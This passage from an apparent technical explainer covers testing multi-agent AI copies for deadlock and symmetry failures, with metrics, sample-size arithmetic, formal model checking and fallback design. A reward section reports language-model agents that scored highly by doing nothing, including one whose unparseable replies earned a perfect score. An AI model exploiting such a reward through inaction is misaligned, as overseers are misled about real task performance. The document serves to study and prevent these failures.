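The programs by Claude Fable 5.1 performed almost as well with unfamiliar partners. Programs by different models also worked well together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. Chirra and colleagues found programs that took complementary roles, signalled which convention they would use, detected when the partner departed from it, and established a new one. Familiarity with the test does not seem to explain the results, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens. Weaker models did worse, and so did programs that weren't repeatedly revised.

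These results don't show that a current model would get through the door if it met its copy without warning. In the kitchen, each program contains a separate policy for each of the two roles, so each cook knows its role from the start. In a card game called Yokai, both players run the same code with separate memories. Two copies of one GPT-6 Astra program scored 7.5, compared with 7.3 for two GPT-6 Astra programs from separate runs. But the players see different cards and have many turns to adjust to each other.

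When told to score as highly as possible with a copy, the more capable models wrote programs that did better with copies but lost more points when paired with strangers. The same models wrote the most compatible programs when asked for compatibility.

### The model or the protocol

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that whether copies coordinate depends on the protocol rather than the model's capability. They use "protocol" to mean everything around the model: who acts when, who can communicate, and what rules the prompt contains. Their best evidence is that adding one paragraph to a Gemini model's prompt reduced deadlock from 90% to zero.

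A protocol can make symmetry breaking impossible by giving the copies identical inputs and no randomness, or trivial by telling each copy exactly what to do.

Between those extremes, the outcome depends heavily on the model. Under the same protocol, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of episodes and Gemini in 90%. Claude often deadlocked even when the schedule had already broken the symmetry. If the players in Sinishaw and colleagues' study did know their numbers, GPT-5.6 Luna used that difference and the Gemma models did not.

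These results probably mean that the protocol has to supply a difference between the copies, and that the model has to recognize the difference and know how to use it. Newer models seem better at recognizing and using it, especially when they have time to test their ideas. But models with greater general ability don't always do better. In Hayler and colleagues' original Cat and Dog game, Qwen3-14B made the right choice, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with roughly 70 times as many parameters, turned on the light regardless of which animal it saw.

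For a developer, the protocol is the better place to start, because an explicit rule about who goes first adds no extra calls to the model, and a weak model can follow it. A rule that a model works out for itself may change when the model is updated or the prompt is reworded. In the Cat and Dog game, for example, renaming the light's two settings to "red" and "blue" changed how often several models removed the wall.

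To measure how much each part contributes, researchers would have to test many models under many protocols. *DPBench* did only some of this. It compared all five models without any remedy except a single round of messages, and it tested nearly all the successful remedies with Gemini only.

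## How to test for these failures before deployment

Whether copies can break a tie depends on both the model and the protocol around it, so a team has to test the two together, in the form it will deploy. Few developers seem to do this. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviewed the system cards that AI companies publish with new models and found only one evaluation with several agents, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. Testing each agent alone is not enough. For example, a robot that yields to everyone looks safe until it meets its copy and both wait for the other to move. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents that are safe individually can still be unsafe as a group.

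A team can look for symmetry failures in six steps:

1. List the encounters in which every good outcome requires the copies to act differently.
2. Start the copies in exactly the same state, with the same prompt, at the same moment.
3. Run them with equal random seeds, then with independent seeds, then against other versions of the policy.
4. Remove the tie-breakers (identifiers, clock differences, messages) one at a time.
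5. Vary the number of copies, the delays and the restarts.
6. Rotate the labels and the order of the options.

### Building a symmetric start

An encounter belongs on the team's list if swapping the copies changes every good outcome, as it does at the door.

Software agents are most likely to clash over things that several of them can change. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) studied cases where an agent reads a value that is then overwritten. When agents took turns, this could happen only if they wrote to the same place more than once and one of them read it between writes. Five of the six scenarios used tools that kept no shared state, so they could not produce the problem. A team that tests only with such tools would wrongly conclude that its agents never clash.

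The copies' observations and positions both have to match. For language models, this means identical prompts and files, and no copy should see another's action before choosing its own. The test software can also break ties by accident. In *DPBench*, for example, Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave a contested fork to the lower-numbered philosopher. A team should write down every such rule, because the deployed system may not have it.

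### Equal seeds, independent seeds and other versions

Exact copies run with the same seed and inputs should behave identically. If they don't, the test setup contains an unintended difference. Comparing this run with one that uses independent seeds helps show what breaks the symmetry.

| Equal seeds | Independent seeds | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Not stuck | Private randomness breaks the tie, so deployed copies must never share a seed |
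| Stuck | Stuck | Nothing breaks the tie, or the policy makes poor use of its randomness |
| Not stuck | Not stuck | The setup still contains some other difference |
| Not stuck | Stuck | Random choices disrupt a rule that otherwise works |

Companies that host language models don't always let testers set the seed. Setting the temperature to zero is a rough substitute.

The team should also test different versions of the policy together. Old and new versions share corridors during a software update, and they may conflict even if each works well with its own copies.

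### Removing the tie-breakers

If the copies get stuck without their identifiers, they were relying on those identifiers to break ties. But removing one tie-breaker at a time can miss a dependence when either of two tie-breakers would be enough. For example, robots that can use either serial numbers or messages won't get stuck if they lose only one. The team should also remove all the tie-breakers and then restore them one by one.

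Test identifiers need the same format as the real ones. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, groups did best when about a third of their agents participated. With random identifiers, GPT-6 Sol did about as well as agents choosing independently would have. But many databases use identifiers that begin with the time of creation. When four agents had different identifiers that shared the same leading digits because they were created in the same millisecond, the agents participated 95% of the time. A test with purely random identifiers would have missed this failure.

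The easiest way to test clock differences is to give one copy a head start and gradually shrink it. If both robots read their sensors at the same moments, ten times a second, a head start of 30 milliseconds goes undetected 70% of the time.

### Changing the numbers, delays and labels

The deadlock rate at one group size is a poor guide to the rate at another, as *DPBench* showed with a larger group. A team should test with two copies, with the usual number, and with the most that could meet. It should also vary message delays from zero to longer than a copy takes to observe and act.

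Restarts need two tests: one where all the copies restart together, as after a power cut, and one where a single copy restarts while it holds a lock. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also includes deliberate timeouts and crashes in its testing checklist for multi-agent systems.

Rotating the labels shows whether a copy's behaviour depends on its name. When Ezaki and colleagues numbered the agents in each group from 1 to 4, GPT-6 Sol's agents participated in 92%, 2%, 100% and 34% of groups respectively. Changing the field name from "agent_id" to "record_id" reduced the identifier's influence on GPT-6 Sol's choices by more than half. The team should also show both copies the options in the same order in some runs and in opposite orders in others, since many models favour whichever option comes first.

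### What to measure

The team should fix its definitions before the first run. The distances and times in this table are only examples.

| Measure | Definition for two robots at a door |
|---|---|
| Time to progress | Seconds from when their paths conflict until one robot clears the door |
| Deadlock rate | Share of runs in which the door is clear and both robots want to pass, but neither moves more than 5 cm for 10 seconds |
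| Livelock rate | Share of runs in which the robots keep moving for 30 seconds, but neither gets closer to its goal than it had already been |
| Fairness | How evenly the robots share first place over many encounters |
| Agreement beyond chance | How much more often they choose alike than independent robots with the same habits would |

If a run reaches its time limit, the team should record its time to progress as at least the limit. Leaving such runs out would remove the failures the test is meant to find.

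*DPBench* measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If agent i succeeds mᵢ times and there are N agents, fairness is:

1 − (sum of |mᵢ − mⱼ| over all i and j) / (2N × total successes)

Two robots that each go first five times score 1. If the split is nine to one, they score 0.6. If one robot always goes first, they score 0.5, the lowest possible score for two robots. If neither robot gets through, the formula divides by zero, so the team should always report the number of successes next to the fairness score.

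To measure agreement beyond chance, the team first needs the agreement expected from independent copies. If each goes with probability p, two copies agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The score is then:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This score is 0 for independent copies and 1 for copies that always choose alike. When Ezaki and colleagues gave GPT-6 Sol's agents a shared identifier, 91% of groups were unanimous, compared with the 19% expected of independent copies, for a score of 0.89. The average participation rate barely changed, so a test that tracked only the average would have missed the problem. Testers still need the raw agreement rate, because the score would not flag two robots that both always wait, since they agree no more often than their habits predict.

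Tests should use the prompt that the team will deploy, because how often copies agree depends heavily on the instructions. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models chose the number 1 only 5.8% of the time when they could pick any number, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match another player.

### A high reward without a single meal

One overall score can hide a complete failure. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, reported 630 episodes with copies of seven models at tables of five, ten and fifteen. Each episode lasted up to five rounds and earned a reward of:

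1.0 × no deadlock + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × unevenness − 0.1 × idling

"No deadlock" is 1 if the philosophers avoided deadlock and 0 if they didn't. Throughput is the number of meals divided by the number if everyone had eaten in every round. Unevenness is the variance in meals between philosophers, and idling is the share of actions in which a philosopher chose to do nothing. The table shows results for five of the models with five philosophers.

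| Model | Average reward | Deadlock | Meals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 1.4 |

Mistral's philosophers never ate, yet they scored far higher than Gemini's and GPT-5.4's. They earned 0.833 for avoiding deadlock and lost 0.006 for idling. They received no penalty for unevenness because they all had zero meals.

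The other four models would have scored slightly higher if their philosophers had avoided deadlock just as often without eating. For example, eating raised Claude's reward by 0.053, but the uneven distribution of meals lowered it by 0.063. In a smaller experiment, a DeepSeek model got a perfect 1.0 in every setting because the software could not read any of its replies as actions, so its philosophers did nothing.

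The results also depend on the definition of deadlock. An episode that ran out of time without a meal kept its bonus in this study but would have counted as a deadlock in *DPBench*. The study also did not test exact symmetry, because the philosophers took turns in a shuffled order and the prompt gave each one its number.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this reward. After training, its philosophers ate less and deadlocked slightly more often, though a single training run isn't enough to establish that the reward caused these changes. A team that trains on such a reward should still count meals separately.

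### How many clean runs are enough

Some remedies in *DPBench* produced no deadlocks in 20 episodes, but the study's confidence interval for the true deadlock rate extends to 16.1%.

If the true deadlock rate is p, the probability of n runs without a deadlock is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out a rate once this probability drops below 5%, which takes about 3/p runs when p is small. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. The method used in *DPBench* is slightly stricter and would require about 3,840. If one deadlock occurs, the first method requires about 4,740 runs in total.

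Testing can be expensive with language models. In the dining philosophers problem, five agents acting for 30 steps make 150 calls to the model, so 3,000 full-length episodes make 450,000. The runs also have to be independent. Running a deterministic policy 3,000 times from the same state provides only one result. Even 3,000 independent runs with one prompt provide little evidence of how the policy will behave when the prompt is worded differently.

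### Why symmetric starts find failures faster

Suppose one encounter in a thousand at the door is so symmetric that the robots can't detect any difference, and they deadlock in 30% of those encounters. With ordinary random starts, the deadlock rate is 0.03%, and the team needs about 10,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deadlock. If every run starts symmetrically, nine runs are enough.

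The team can then multiply the two rates to estimate how often deadlock will occur in use:

1/1,000 × 30% = 0.03%

Completing 3,000 symmetric runs without a failure would limit the risk from symmetric encounters to about one in a million encounters overall. The least reliable part of this figure is the estimate of how often symmetric encounters occur. An estimate based on records from ordinary days could be far too low, because a power cut may synchronize a whole warehouse at once.

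Testing only from symmetric starts also misses some failures. The Claude philosophers that kept waiting in *DPBench* got stuck even though they were taking turns. The team therefore also needs some runs from ordinary starts and some in which the copies differ slightly.

### Safety and liveness

Formal checking can cover every possible run of a simplified model. It begins with an exact statement of what the system should do, expressed as safety and liveness properties. A safety property rules out something bad, such as both robots being in the doorway at once, and a liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as a waiting robot getting through.

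*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction between safety and liveness properties precise. A run that violates a safety property does so at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair the violation. With a liveness property, any finite run could still continue in a way that satisfies it. No test can therefore disprove liveness, because robots that have stood still for ten hours might move in the eleventh.

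A team needs to check both safety and liveness properties. Robots that never enter the doorway avoid collisions but don't get through, just as Mistral's philosophers mostly avoided deadlock without eating. Lamport points out in *Session 9 Liveness* that adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property, so a test can disprove the claim that one robot gets through within a minute.

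The term "deadlock freedom" can cause confusion because it has two meanings. Alpern and Schneider class freedom from deadlock as a safety property. Lamport notes that programmers also use the term for a stronger liveness property, which rules out livelock as well. Neither property rules out starvation, so one robot may still never get a turn.

Liveness usually depends on fairness assumptions, which concern how the system chooses which process acts next rather than who benefits. Under weak fairness, if a step stays possible from some point on, the process must eventually take it. Strong fairness requires this even if the step repeatedly becomes possible and then impossible.

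Suppose a robot waits at a door that other robots keep using, so the door is repeatedly but never continuously free. The robot could wait forever under weak fairness, but not under strong fairness. Lamport gives a similar example, in which a checking program finds a run where one process waits forever while others repeatedly take their turns. He advises engineers to know whether their design depends on strong fairness, since real software may not provide it.

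### Checking FireWire's coin flips

FireWire, a standard for connecting video and audio devices, has a version of the doorway problem. Whenever somebody adds or removes a device, the devices elect a new leader by sending each other "be my parent" requests. Sometimes two devices send each other this request at the same time.

Each device then flips a coin to choose a short wait (760 to 850 nanoseconds) or a long one (1,590 to 1,670). If the coins differ, the device with the short wait sends its request first, and the other accepts and becomes the leader. If the coins match, the requests may cross again, and both devices flip again.

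Kwiatkowska, Norman and Sproston studied this procedure in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Deadline Properties* using PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities across all possible runs of a model. The coin flips have known probabilities, but the exact delays don't, so PRISM checks every permitted timing and reports the worst case. PRISM confirmed that the devices eventually elect a leader with probability 1. PRISM's *IEEE 1394 FireWire Root Contention Protocol* also gives the lowest probability of electing a leader by various deadlines.

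| Deadline (nanoseconds) | Short wire | Long wire |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 62.5% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 78.1% | 62.5% |
| 6,000 | 93.2% | 85.2% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 97.5% |

The first few figures for the short wire are easy to reproduce. The coins differ in the first round 50% of the time, and that round finishes within 2,000 nanoseconds. By 3,000, the devices also have time to both draw the short wait once and then differ, which adds 1/4 × 1/2, or 12.5%. By 4,000, they also have time to both draw the long wait once (another 12.5%) or the short wait twice (3.1%) before differing, for a total of 78.1%.

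The calculation can also guide the design. A tie between two short waits wastes less time than a tie between two long ones, so a coin slightly biased toward the short wait is faster on average than a fair one. If we use the longest permitted waits and ignore the wire delay, the best coin picks the short wait about 58% of the time and reduces the average time from about 2,930 nanoseconds to 2,860.

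The main obstacle is the number of states. The full model has 4,157 states with a short wire and no deadline, but about 172 million with a long wire and a deadline of 10,000 nanoseconds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore also used a simplified model with fewer than 700,000 states. It allows every behavior of the full model, and possibly others, so its worst case is at least as bad as the full model's. The two models gave the same probabilities for the deadlines they compared.

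The dining philosophers problem causes the same difficulty. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers* limits how many moves the scheduler can make a hungry philosopher wait. The model has 28,940 states with three philosophers and a limit of four moves, and 18.7 million with four philosophers and a limit of ten.

### What a check of a learned policy leaves out

Unlike FireWire's rule, a neural network's policy can't be written out on a page. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes a tool called COOL-MC that queries the policy instead. It starts from the first state of a hand-written model of the environment, gets the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. Storm, a program similar to PRISM, then checks the resulting model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language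 Models* (2025) uses Storm to check language models, assuming that the language model has no memory and always takes the same action in the same state.

This assumption excludes memory and private randomness, two of the main ways copies come to act differently. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* notes that, for the properties it checks, no policy can beat the best deterministic, memoryless policy. That is true when one policy controls everything, but not when two copies each choose separately, as the XOR game shows.

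The hand-written model can also leave out the cause of a failure. The FireWire model assumes that the two coins are independent, so it cannot reveal that two devices share a seed. With a language model, the state includes the whole conversation, and there are far too many possible conversations to check. Updating the language model or changing its prompt also creates a new policy, so the old result may no longer apply.

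Teams can get more from formal checking by applying it to the small protocol around the policy, such as a lock or a numbering rule. They can then test how reliably the policy follows that protocol.

### When copies get stuck anyway

Some copies will still get stuck after deployment, so the system needs a way to detect this and recover. The simplest way is a timeout, which makes a robot try something else after waiting for a set period. Lamport recommends treating a timeout as an event that can happen at any moment, because a well-designed system should stay correct even if the timeout comes too early. Testers can check this by triggering the timeout at awkward times, such as when the other robot is halfway through the door.

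A timeout that all copies share can be symmetric too. If both robots wait ten seconds and then reverse, the deadlock turns into a livelock. The fallback therefore needs its own tie-breaker, such as a private random delay or a rule that the robot with the higher serial number reverses.

A watchdog is a separate program that monitors the system and steps in when progress stops. It should measure progress rather than activity, because robots in livelock stay active without making progress. If each robot has its own watchdog, the watchdogs are also copies and may both order the same manoeuvre at the same time. A single watchdog that monitors both robots avoids this by ordering only one to back up. When the watchdog is a language model, Anderson recommends using a different model from the agents, ideally from another family, because instances of the same model tend to fail together.

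As a last resort, a person can easily choose which robot goes first. But copies tend to call for help at the same time, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power failure. If 600 robots get stuck at once and ten operators need two minutes for each, the last robot waits two hours. Until an operator answers, the robots need a safe default. Standing still is safe for robots at a door, but not for two aircraft on a collision course.

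Backstops run so rarely that ordinary tests may never trigger them. To test one, a team can switch off the main tie-breaker and rerun the test with the copies in a symmetric starting state.
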